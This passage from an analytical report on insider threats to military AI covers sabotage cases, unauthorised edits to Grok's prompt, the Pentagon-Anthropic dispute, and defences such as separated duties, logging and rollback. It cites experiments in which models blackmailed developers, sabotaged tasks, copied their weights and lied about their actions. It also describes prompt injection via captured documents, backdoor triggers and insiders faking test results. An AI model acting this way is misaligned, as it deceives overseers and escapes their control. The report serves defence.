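Suppose the enemy has ten net patterns to choose from. Without a copy of the model, it has to pick one blindly, and the detector will find 45% of its launchers on average. With a copy, it can identify the best pattern, under which the detector finds only 20%. It could also learn which pattern is best from its losses, but this is slow, and launchers are destroyed for many reasons besides the detector.

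The leak doesn't change the model's file at headquarters or its test score, and its accuracy in the field stays the same until the new nets reach the front. But the staff no longer have reason to expect the score to hold, because the enemy now knows in advance how the detector will respond and can choose what to show it.

Leaked training data is less directly useful to the enemy. It shows which terrain, seasons and vehicles the developers had pictures of, and therefore which were rare or missing in the detector's training. The enemy can also train its own detector on the pictures and look for camouflage nets that fool it. Those nets will probably often fool the original detector too.

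Closing the leaker's account doesn't recover the stolen copy of the model. Retraining changes the weights, but a new model trained mostly on the same images is likely to share many of the old one's weaknesses. Ukrainian companies use encryption to protect the models in captured drones, but it doesn't protect a model from an employee who holds the key.

### Leaks of secrets

The best-known insider cases are leaks of classified information. Pistillo and colleagues list several people who had authorised access to it. Chelsea Manning was an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, Edward Snowden was a National Security Agency contractor, and Harold Martin was an IT specialist at a defence contractor. Robert Hanssen was a senior FBI official, and Ana Montes was the senior Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Some hid what they were doing for decades.

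These cases are strong evidence that vetted staff can take secrets out of secure organisations, but much weaker evidence about sabotage, because someone who can read a file may not be able to change it. For example, an analyst with a copy of every target record in a region might not have permission to edit any of them.

Insiders have also stolen from AI companies. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of trade secrets theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). He had taken hundreds of confidential documents on AI chip technology to build a start-up in China. Reese and colleagues also cite accusations against former engineers at Tesla and Yahoo, but concede that many of their examples appear to be theft, not attacks on models.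 They describe a case at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, as perhaps more interesting.

### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern. In a statement quoted in English by Futurism, the company accused him of having "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, but said this did not affect its commercial projects or large models. A rumour had put the damage at over 8,000 graphics processors and millions of dollars, which the company called exaggerated, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024).

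ByteDance then sued the former intern, accusing him of altering code and asking for 8 million yuan and a public apology, according to Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. A district court in Beijing accepted the case. The outcome became widely known in October 2026, when the former intern, Tian Keyu, gave Bloomberg an interview. The court found that he had broken his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and give up all his wages, according to ITHome's *挑战李飞飞*, which summarises the interview.

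Tian admits that he was wrong but describes a less serious act than the company did, saying he shut down a program another intern was running to free computing power for other researchers. A finding of breach of contract doesn't settle whether he also altered code to spoil the training. Both sides agree that an intern could interfere with a colleague's training run. The published accounts don't show that he planted hidden behaviour in a model or that a damaged model reached users.

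### The engineer who deleted 89 terabytes

A less famous case led to a conviction. China's top prosecutor disclosed it in August 2026 as Beijing's first criminal case about damage to AI models, according to Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026). An engineer surnamed Wang worked in a technology company's short-drama department. In July and August 2024 the department told its staff three times to move their data off a group of servers because it would soon lose the right to use them. Wang confirmed that he had read the notices.

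On 3 September he logged in to the old servers with his account, which still worked. He found a directory belonging to the company's games department, used the highest administrator rights to start deleting everything in it, and went home. Maintenance staff noticed and stopped the deletion 17 hours later. By then it had destroyed 89 terabytes, including years of training material and models the company had developed itself.

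Wang said he had thought the data was no longer needed. Prosecutors found that he had agreed to run an acquaintance's model on the company's computers, and concluded that he was making room for it. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and a higher court rejected his appeal.

If the prosecutors are right, Wang wanted computing resources and had no interest in harming the games department. The company had announced the end of his access but had not closed the account. It is also worrying that nobody noticed the deletion until the next day, even though at a steady rate it would have removed more than 5 terabytes an hour. An insider who changed a few hundred labels would leave far fewer signs.

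### Changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X, provides evidence of a change to what a working model told people. Like most chatbots, Grok receives a system prompt, a text of instructions that comes before every user's question. Anyone who can edit that text can change the answers to all users at once without touching the model's weights, so a hash check on the model file would find nothing.

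In February 2025, Grok's instructions briefly made it ignore sources that called Elon Musk and Donald Trump top spreaders of misinformation. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said a new employee had made the change and that he wished the employee had asked for confirmation first. A former xAI engineer publicly asked whether people could really edit the prompt without review.

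Three months later, Grok started telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects such as business software. In a statement printed in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. The company promised to publish its prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI had already blamed the February incident on an unauthorised change.

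xAI gave no name and no technical details. Its statement is good evidence that the review could fail, since a company has little reason to invent such an embarrassment, but weaker evidence about who was responsible, because blaming one employee protects everyone else. Grok's own replies blamed a "rogue employee", which is no evidence at all, because a chatbot doesn't know who edited its instructions.

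Authorised changes can do as much harm as unauthorised ones. In July 2025 Grok posted Nazi references, and xAI traced this to an update to code that feeds into the chatbot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation, which doesn't mention any unauthorised act. A government employee who made such an update in good faith would still fit the "unwitting" part of the US definition.

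Users noticed the May change quickly because the answers were absurd. If someone told a language model in a headquarters to play down reports about one enemy brigade, its summaries would still look normal. Maven now uses xAI's models, among others, according to Palantir's Sankar, but these incidents concern only the public chatbot. The sabotage cases described here all come from commercial companies, and none involves a military model in service. They show that staff have had enough access to do serious damage, but not how often anyone tampers with a targeting system.

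### When the insider controls the test

Testers can check a model for changes by rerunning a fixed test set, a guarded collection of examples with known answers. If the developer who altered the model also controls the test set, they can make sure the sabotage doesn't affect any example in it, or report an old score. An administrator working with them could delete the log entry that shows who opened the files.

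Checks on recent pictures have the same weakness, because a headquarters that asks a data engineer for a random sample has to trust that it is random. The earlier detector is right about 92% of uncovered vehicles and 40% of netted ones, so its accuracy is about 61% in a sector where 60% of vehicles are under nets. If the engineer secretly removes two-thirds of the netted vehicles from the sample, the measured accuracy rises to about 75%, and the staff will see only a moderate problem.

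Retraining also helps little while the saboteur still has access. If a force retrains every month and needs three months to identify a dishonest annotator, the annotator can corrupt three versions of the model. Dismissing the annotator prevents new bad labels, but the old ones stay in the training data until someone uses the provenance records to find and correct them.

### Separated duties and two-person approval

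The most basic protection is to separate duties so that nobody controls a change from start to finish. One group labels the training pictures and another labels the test pictures. Developers don't run the final test, and the administrators who install the model don't keep the logs. A saboteur then needs either a partner on another team or a change that the other teams won't notice.

**Two-person approval** applies the same idea to a single action. Nobody can install a model, edit a system prompt or change a target record until a second authorised person agrees. The software has to enforce this rule, because people can get round a review process, as someone did at xAI in May 2025.

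Two-person approval also depends on the second person reading the changes. If a reviewer catches 60% of harmful changes when reading carefully, but has time to read only one change in three and approves the rest unread, the review catches 20% of harmful changes. A force can raise that figure by requiring approval only for changes that could affect many recommendations, so that reviewers have fewer to read.

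Both measures require staff and time. The Americans who retrained Maven's algorithms overnight in 2022 would have needed more people to follow them, and a drone unit at the front may have only one technician. An emergency exception can help if using it immediately alerts another team, since a saboteur could otherwise declare a false emergency to avoid the checks.

### Logs, tests and training runs

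Administrators can't quietly edit a log if the system immediately sends each entry to a machine that another team runs. They could cut the connection before doing anything suspicious, but the gap would be a reason to investigate. A log is of little use if nobody reads it. In AFCEA's *AI as an Insider Threat*, Shaun Rieth, a contract cybersecurity analyst for an Air Force weather wing, recommends tracking all changes, letting only vetted people access the code and training data, and planning in advance how to disable an AI that misbehaves.

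TrojAI, the US intelligence programme on finding backdoors, shows how an outside body can run a test. The National Institute of Standards and Technology kept the test models hidden and ran each team's software itself in an isolated virtual machine. This was inconvenient for the teams because their software had to run unattended, and if it crashed, they had to upload a new version and wait up to about ten minutes for the system to check for submissions again. A military developer would have similar trouble finding out why a detector failed a test they couldn't see.

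The people who hold the test also need their own labels. If the developer's annotators supply the pictures and labels, an insider can still access the test before the developer hands it over.

Reproducible training lets a second team check that a model came from the recorded data and code. The developers save the settings and random choices used in training, and the second team repeats the run. If everything is identical, including the computers, the new model file may match the original exactly. In practice, processors working in parallel can add numbers in a different order, which produces tiny differences that grow during training. The team then has to compare the two models' answers instead of their files, and may miss a backdoor whose trigger it doesn't know.

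A successful rerun of the training also reproduces any poison in the recorded data, so it is mainly a check on developers and administrators. It roughly doubles the computing cost. An army can afford that for a launcher detector, but not for a commercial language model, whose training text it also doesn't have.

Reese and colleagues also describe Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which keeps replacing its computing environments with fresh ones, so an insider's changes disappear at the next refresh. This works only if the copy used to rebuild the environments is clean. The system also limits each person's access to the resources their job requires and continuously checks users, including those inside the company.

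### Rollback

If a force discovers tampering, the quickest repair is often to roll back to an earlier version of the model or dataset that it still trusts. This can take minutes if the old version is ready to install. Deciding how far back to go is harder. Suppose investigators catch a data engineer in September and know that the engineer got access in March, but not when the sabotage began. The last version they can trust is from February, so it wasn't trained on the nets that the enemy introduced over the summer.

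The force also needs copies that the insider couldn't reach. If the administrator who altered the model also manages the backups, the February version may be altered too. An offline copy signed by another team is safer, but it has to include the data and code as well, or the developers won't have a clean way to build a new model. Restoring a clean copy also won't secure any information the insider has already leaked.

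### Monitoring the staff

The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) cites a directive that requires US agencies to monitor users' activity on all national security systems, including unclassified systems that hold information about weapons or military operations. Under the minimum standards, staff with clearances must sign an agreement that their activity on the networks is subject to monitoring. Insider threat teams can also draw on personnel and payroll files, travel records, reports of foreign contacts and polygraph results.

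Monitoring users for sabotage is inefficient because saboteurs are rare. Suppose 10 of Maven's 100,000 users are saboteurs, and the software flags 90% of saboteurs and 1% of everyone else. It will flag 9 saboteurs and about 1,000 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be correct. If each case takes an investigator four hours, the team will spend about 4,000 hours on them. Investigators could make the list much shorter by starting with the few people who can alter models or target records.

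Heavy surveillance can also harm morale, and critics object that people who feel watched report less. This is a serious problem for insider threat programmes, which depend on colleagues speaking up. DISA's training aid says employees already fail to report warning signs, partly because they lack training and partly because they are reluctant to turn in a co-worker. The broad official definition may make this worse, because an annotator who realises they mislabelled a thousand pictures has technically been an unwitting insider threat and may decide to say nothing.

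The US rules take some account of the risk that monitoring discourages reporting. Obama's order bars insider-threat programmes from targeting disclosures protected by whistleblower laws, agencies must consult civil liberties and privacy officials, and the 2024 guide recommends including whistleblower protection officials when an agency plans its programme. Staff may still not trust these protections. How much monitoring reduces reporting probably depends on how people who recently admitted mistakes were treated.

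Separated duties and two-person approval strain trust less than close monitoring does, because they apply to everyone and don't require anyone to study a colleague's finances. They also catch honest mistakes. It seems sensible to use them first and reserve close monitoring for the small group who could bypass them, such as administrators with the highest access rights. An agency can also let staff report their own errors to the model's maintainers without automatically opening a security case, so that wrong labels get corrected before the next training run.

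## Whether suppliers and AI agents count as insiders

Annotators and administrators clearly count as insiders, but people disagree about whether AI agents and the company that supplied the model do. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools and permissions of its own.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from national security systems. The US normally reserves this label for companies from hostile countries,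 according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* quotes a March filing in which government lawyers called Anthropic's access to the Pentagon's "technical and operational warfighting infrastructure" an unacceptable risk. The Pentagon's written justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its technology chief. He added that the Pentagon would be operating a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

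The next premise is that Anthropic keeps its own limits on use and might enforce them. Michael wrote that the company had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation.

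The Pentagon concluded that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behaviour, before or during fighting. That conclusion depends mostly on whether Anthropic had access to the model, because a company that objects to an operation can only complain if it has no access. The evidence that Anthropic had objected to an operation was also weak. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use of Claude. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage limits.

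### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic told the appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, the company can't see how it is used or control it, and has no "kill switch", Axios' *Anthropic* reports. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its public-sector business, gave the details in a sworn declaration. Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor and can't see users' prompts. A monitor inside Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic also can't patch the model like ordinary software, so it has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before installing it.

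This evidence comes from one side of a lawsuit, but the Pentagon did not contradict it, though it runs the systems and had good reason to. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude. In a second declaration a week later, he wrote only about the risk in new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were telling the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's true concern.

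Anthropic's point about testing is weaker. The Pentagon's testers give a new model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with baselines. They would probably notice if the model refused to plan strikes, but probably not if it had a backdoor, so acceptance tests offer poor protection against a supplier that deliberately poisons its next version. The tests have this weakness with every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other black-box model.

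Michael's memo also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. A deployed model can't degrade this way if nobody retrains it. It can still become outdated, but not because of anything the supplier does to it.

### Hosting, updates and weights

Whether a supplier can interfere with a model in use depends on who runs it, who installs new versions and who controls the weights.

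A supplier that hosts the model on its own servers can change the system prompt, swap in another model or switch the service off. Masnick (2026) writes that in June 2026 Anthropic cut off access to two models it had just released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government put export controls on them. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic was complying with the government, but the episode shows how fast a supplier can withdraw a model when it controls access.

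A customer that hosts the model itself is safer, unless the software installs the supplier's updates automatically. The customer also needs a copy of the weights that works without the supplier's help. If the weights are encrypted and the supplier renews the key every month, the supplier can stop the model by letting the key expire.

| Arrangement | What the supplier can do to a model in use |
|---|---|
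| Supplier hosts the model | Change it or stop it at once |
| Customer hosts it, and updates install automatically | Change it with the next update |
| Customer hosts it, but it needs the supplier's key | Stop it when the key expires |
| Customer hosts it with usable weights, and tests and installs each version | Nothing, though it can alter the next version before delivery |

According to the evidence in the California case, Claude Gov belongs in the last row, but that evidence concerns only Anthropic. If a contractor or cloud company runs the servers, its administrators may be able to reach a model that the developer can't, so the same questions apply to them.

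A headquarters can check part of this by cutting its connection to the supplier during an exercise and seeing whether the model keeps working. A one-day test won't reveal a key that expires monthly, so somebody also has to read the software's settings and licence.

A supplier's promises about use do not affect its technical power. A company that hosts the model and accepts all lawful uses can interrupt an operation more easily than one that objects to two uses but has handed over the weights. A single employee of the hosting company might also be able to interrupt an operation without permission, as the changes to Grok's instructions suggest.

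Even in the last row, a supplier has some leverage because it can refuse to deliver the next model. Judge Gregory Katsas of the appeals court raised this at a hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. He said it hardly matters whether one looks at the current model or the next one, since AI will be "totally different" in three months. The Pentagon could keep running the old model, but it would slowly become outdated. Still, refusing to sell is ordinary commercial pressure and doesn't use access to the customer's systems.

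### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

Section 3252, the older law, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary ruling for Anthropic in March and struck down this designation on 27 August. In her view, the law targets covert acts, and a company that openly insists on contract terms has not committed one. She noted that many defence software suppliers could slip an unwanted function into an update. She also found procedural faults: the Pentagon never explained why milder measures would not work, and its risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, although Pentagon rules assign that assessment to the under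 secretary for intelligence.

The other law, Section 4713, covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld this designation two to one on 25 September. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the law doesn't require a bad motive.

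According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The judges considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. They also cited cases where the model had refused tasks. One refusal that the government raised in California came from the ordinary commercial version, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using, and Anthropic helped resolve it.

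A trained refusal is a form of supplier control because it can stop a task in the middle of an operation without anyone at the company intervening. But the refusal is already in the model when the Pentagon tests it, so testers can look for it if they know which tasks to try.

The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, argued that "manipulate" should be read in line with the hostile acts listed beside it. Otherwise, she warned, the government could exclude any contractor that enforces lawful terms the government dislikes. National Law Review points out that the ruling could even cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. If the power to change or withdraw a product is enough to make a supplier a risk, almost every supplier of hosted software would count as one.

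The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

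### Motives on both sides

Neither court found that Anthropic planned sabotage. Lin saw no "articulable basis" for suspecting it, and the D.C. majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. By the May hearing, the government's lawyer presented trust as the main issue and spoke of a real prospect that Anthropic would add new red lines.

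The courts disagreed about the government's motive. Anthropic says the Pentagon punished it for public criticism, and Lin agreed. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have forced Anthropic to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed the company about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". Both actions make it unlikely that the officials feared sabotage.

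The D.C. majority saw the case as a contract dispute. The Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy and had kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. That is a fair argument that retaliation didn't start the quarrel, but it doesn't explain why officials needed a national security label to end a contract.

The official definition of an insider includes those who cause harm unwittingly, so a supplier can count as one without any bad motive. But it must have access, and on the undisputed evidence, Anthropic had no access to the deployed Claude. Anthropic was more like a developer who has finished the job and left, but may return with the next version.

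### Apollo Research's memo

AI agents have access, often to a great deal. Models now run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Staff can also build agents on its general AI platform, GenAI.mil, which has over 1.3 million users, and these agents are allowed to work with the Pentagon's most sensitive unclassified data. In June 2026, Pistillo and colleagues, three of whom work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and sabotage, argued that insider-risk programmes should cover models with classified access.

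The memo lists harmful behaviour that researchers have seen in experiments. Models have secretly reported information to outsiders, blackmailed developers, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy their own weights elsewhere. Some have tried to use tools they were not allowed to use or lied about what they had done. Simple mistakes matter too, such as sending a secret file to the wrong person.

Existing rules mostly define an insider as "a person" or "personnel". A security team may therefore have no procedure for an AI agent that behaves suspiciously, even if the same behavior by an analyst would start an inquiry.

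Pistillo and colleagues caution that a model that misbehaves in a controlled adversarial test will not necessarily do so in deployment. Researchers design such tests to provoke misbehaviour, so the results show what a model can do but are weak evidence of how often it would do so in an office. In 2026, however, AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in several incidents outside such tests.

### Whether an insider has to be a person

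One objection to the memo is that "insider" implies someone who can be loyal or disloyal, understands the rules and can be held accountable for breaking them. On this view, an agent that deletes a target database is faulty equipment. Calling it an insider could also help the people responsible avoid blame. An official who gave an untested agent permission to delete records would probably prefer an inquiry into the agent to one into that decision.

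The objection is right about blame but less convincing about security. An administrator can take away an agent's right to delete records without settling whether the agent understands anything. An agent differs from other faulty equipment because it holds an account and chooses which permissions to use. An agent with write access can edit the target database, whereas an image detector that labels a truck as a launcher can only give a wrong answer.

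Agents also give outsiders a new way into a system. If an enemy hides an instruction in a document that is later captured, an agent that reads the document may follow the instruction and use its own permissions to send files out. The log would show only activity by an authorised account, as it would if someone had used a stolen password.

So it seems reasonable to treat an agent as an insider when deciding what it may access, and as equipment when deciding who is responsible for any damage it causes. Several measures that work on people depend on traits a model lacks, so Pistillo and colleagues overstate the similarity when they call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people.

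### Access limits and monitoring

Access limits also work well for AI agents, and are easier to apply to them than to staff. An administrator can give an agent a separate account for each task, with permission to read 40 files and change none, and close the account an hour later, which few analysts would accept. But agents are most useful when they have broad access, so users will press for more.

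Continuous monitoring can also be applied to AI agents. Software can record every command an agent gives, without the privacy and morale problems of watching employees. False alarms are still a problem. If a headquarters' agents take 50,000 actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, reviewers have 500 false alarms a day to check.

A more practical approach is to require human approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or sending data off the network. One or two people can handle 200 of these a day if each takes three minutes to approve. The approval has to come before the action, because an agent can delete a database faster than anyone can read an alert.

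Two-person approval fails if both "people" are copies of the same model. The copies are likely to share blind spots, and the same hidden instruction might mislead both. A different model is a better reviewer, and a human is probably still the best one for the most serious actions.

### Vetting and deterrence

Security vetting looks at a person's debts, foreign contacts and past conduct. A model has no such history, and the nearest equivalent is the origin of its training data and weights, which an army can't trace for a commercial language model.

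Pistillo and colleagues propose replacing vetting with adversarial tests in conditions that resemble the agent's actual job. Testers can run a model through thousands of situations, which they can't do with an employee. But an agent that passes every test may still do harm. If the probability of a harmful act in any one task is p, the probability of passing n independent tests without one is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a clean record over 3,000 tests only makes it unlikely that p is above 0.1%. At that rate, an agent doing 50,000 tasks a day would average 50 harmful acts a day. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves in use as it did in the tests, which the memo's caveat leaves uncertain.

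A supplier can also replace an approved model with a new version that keeps the old name and account but behaves differently, whereas a vetted employee remains the same person. Any approval should therefore end when the version changes. Pistillo and colleagues similarly want reliability to be validated continuously, not just once at purchase.

Punishment can't deter an AI agent the way it can deter a person. The engineer who deleted 89 terabytes went to prison, and his sentence may make other engineers more careful, but a model has no salary or freedom to lose. Threatening it with punishment only adds words to its instructions, which might change its answers, but not reliably.

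Deterrence still works on the people who supply an AI agent or are responsible for it, if someone has recorded who they are. Every agent therefore needs a named owner who approved its permissions and is accountable for them, and suppliers need contracts that make them liable for faults they hid.

An administrator can close a dangerous agent's account in seconds, without having to prove intent first. But unlike a dismissed employee, the agent may have a thousand copies of the same model at work in other headquarters. If the fault is in the model's weights, every copy has it, and closing one account leaves the rest running.

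## Telling the failures apart, and remedies that conflict

When a headquarters starts getting bad recommendations, its staff usually can't tell at first whether the data, the model or a colleague is at fault. A missed launcher looks the same on the map in all three cases. The staff need to find the cause before they retrain the model, because retraining doesn't correct a wrong target record, and it gives a dishonest data engineer another chance to tamper.

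The invented launcher detector from earlier was right about 868 of the 1,000 pictures in its fixed test set, and for months a brigade's own spot checks gave similar results. Now drone crews keep finding launchers it missed, and two recommended targets turn out to be fuel trucks.

The staff can keep using the detector during the investigation if they check each recommendation by hand. They should save copies of the installed model, its settings, the logs and the recent pictures before anyone tries a repair. Reinstalling the model might fix the problem in ten minutes, but it would overwrite the best evidence of what went wrong.

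### Rerunning the fixed test set

The quickest check is to rerun the fixed test set. The staff have to do this on the brigade's own computers, with the model and software installed there, because the brigade's copy may have a fault that the developers' copy doesn't.

Accuracy varies by chance from one random sample of new pictures to another. This test reuses the same pictures, so an unchanged detector should give the same answers, except perhaps in a few borderline cases where a different processor rounds a number differently. The staff should compare individual answers as well as the total. If the detector scores 868 again but 40 answers have changed, 20 from wrong to right and 20 from right to wrong, the brigade is probably running a different model or different settings.

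Language models need more careful testing, since most generate text partly at random. Testers can switch off the randomness, or ask each question many times and compare how often each answer appears.

### When the fixed score holds but field results fall

If the answers are the same as before, the staff should suspect drift or bad live data. Analysts can separate the two by tracing recent bad recommendations to the step where each went wrong. Suppose they trace 40. In 27, the picture is sharp and its position is correct, but the detector gave the wrong label, mostly to vehicles under nets. In eight, the label is right but the position is 25 metres off, and all eight pictures came from one drone. In the other five, the label and position are right, but the target file describes a depot that closed two years ago.

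This brigade has an outdated model, a faulty sensor and stale records, and retraining would help with at most 27 of the 40 errors. Staff who stopped at the first explanation they found would fix only part of the problem.

The comparison needs information from outside the system, such as a picture from another sensor, a surveyed point on the ground or a report from someone who has been there. Checking a target file against a copy of itself doesn't show whether the file is accurate.

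The software that crops pictures and converts measurements between the camera and the model can also cause failures. Engineers can run the fixed test twice, first feeding the pictures straight into the model, then running the original camera files through the whole chain of software. If the score falls only in the second run, retraining the model is the wrong repair.

### When the fixed score changes

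If the answers to the fixed test have changed, staff should compare the installed model's hash with the approved version's, then look up who approved the last change.

If the hash has changed and the change has a valid approval, the cause is probably a bad update, such as retraining on netted vehicles that made the detector worse at recognizing uncovered ones. If nobody approved the change, the staff should suspend the accounts that could have made it and restore a trusted version. They can find out afterwards whether a technician just installed the wrong file.

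The hash may also match even though the answers have changed. Someone may have raised the confidence threshold for displaying a box from 50% to 70%, which would hide launchers without changing the weights. With a language model, the cause may be a new system prompt. Hashes and approvals therefore need to cover settings, prompts and software. They also need to cover the test set, because swapping its pictures would change the score too.

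The Pentagon already requires similar records for software that developers write with AI's help. An instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. With a record like that for its detector, the brigade could look up which version it was supposed to have.

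### When the misses share a feature

A backdoor may leave every score unchanged. Suppose the detector's overall accuracy is normal, but it missed seven uncovered launchers with a white triangle on the roof, and the staff can find no vehicle with a triangle that it got right. The detector normally gets about 8% of uncovered vehicles wrong, so the chance of it missing all seven is 0.08⁷, or about 1 in 48 million.

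A small cluster can be a coincidence. With three launchers, the chance of that would be about 1 in 2,000, but an analyst who checked 1,000 unrelated features, such as colour, heading and time of day, would have a 40% chance of finding at least one such coincidence. It's better to test the suspicion on new pictures. The staff can take 50 pictures of launchers that the detector finds, add the triangle with image-editing software and run them again, then repeat the test with a circle of the same size. If the detector misses 48 launchers with the triangle and three with the circle, the triangle is very likely the cause.

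This experiment can't show whether someone planted the weakness, but provenance records might. If one supplier delivered 200 pictures of launchers with triangles, all labelled "truck", the mislabelling was probably deliberate. If no training picture contains a triangle, a developer may have edited the weights, or the model may have a natural blind spot. Whatever the cause, the brigade should use a second sensor to check vehicles with triangles.

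| Failure | First sign | Confirming test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or stale record | The label is right but the target is wrong | Compare the record with independent, recent evidence | Correct it and check records from the same source |
| Faulty sensor or processing | Errors follow one drone or one software update | Survey a known point; run the fixed test through the whole chain | Repair it and discard the affected data |
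| Outdated model | The fixed score holds but field accuracy falls | Label a random sample of recent pictures | Retrain and test again |
| Altered model or settings | Answers to the fixed test change | Compare hashes, settings and approvals | Restore a trusted version and investigate access |
| Backdoor or blind spot | Scores hold but misses share a feature | Add the feature to pictures the model gets right | Use a second sensor; retrain on verified data with counterexamples |
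| Leaked model | The enemy quickly finds the best camouflage | Search access and download logs | Close the access and retrain on different data |

### Where the diagnosis breaks down

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, offers a simpler rule. A slow change in a system's performance is more likely to come from drift, and an abrupt change is more likely to come from an attack. That is a reasonable first guess for an office network, but drift can be abrupt in war, since an enemy can cover its launchers in a weekend and a brigade can move from desert to forest overnight. The guidance itself lists an abrupt change, a data feed switching from miles to kilometres, as a cause of drift. An attack can also be gradual, because a patient saboteur may alter only a few labels a week.

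A leaked model is easy to mistake for an outdated one. In both cases, the model's score on a fixed test set holds steady while its accuracy in the field falls. If the enemy is unusually good at choosing camouflage nets that fool the model, that hints at a leak but doesn't prove it.

All the comparisons also depend on the approved version being sound. If it already had a backdoor when the testers recorded its answers, its later answers will still match the recorded ones, and its hash will match too.

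The procedure is weakest when an insider controls the test, because they can send back last month's results. Another team can check the testers by secretly submitting a deliberately damaged copy of the detector. The reported score should fall. If it is still 868, either someone is inventing results or the test isn't running on the submitted model. This check works only if the insider doesn't recognise the damaged copy. If nobody outside the insider's team has labelled pictures of their own, the staff have no independent score and must rely on what the drone crews see.

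### Updating or freezing

If the brigade finds that its model is outdated, the usual remedy is to retrain it, but each round of retraining adds data that few people have checked and gives insiders another chance to tamper. Finch, in *Securing Artificial Intelligence is Vital to New Command, Control Network*, warns that the models in the Pentagon's planned joint command network will need continual training on data from less secure networks. He works for the security company Everfox and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the risk he describes is real.

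Freezing the model avoids these risks by keeping exactly what the testers verified, while the world around it changes.

The trade-off allows for a compromise. Suppose the detector is 87% accurate after each retraining, its accuracy then falls by 2 percentage points a month, and each retraining has a 2% chance of letting in a harmful change.

| Retraining | Average accuracy | Chance of at least one harmful change in a year |
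|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 75% | 2% |
| Every three months | 84% | 8% |
| Every month | 86% | 22% |
| Every week | 87% | 65% |

Retraining quarterly instead of yearly raises accuracy by 9 points and risk by 6 points. Moving from monthly to weekly retraining adds less than one point of accuracy but nearly triples the risk. Shorter intervals would be more worthwhile if the enemy changed faster.

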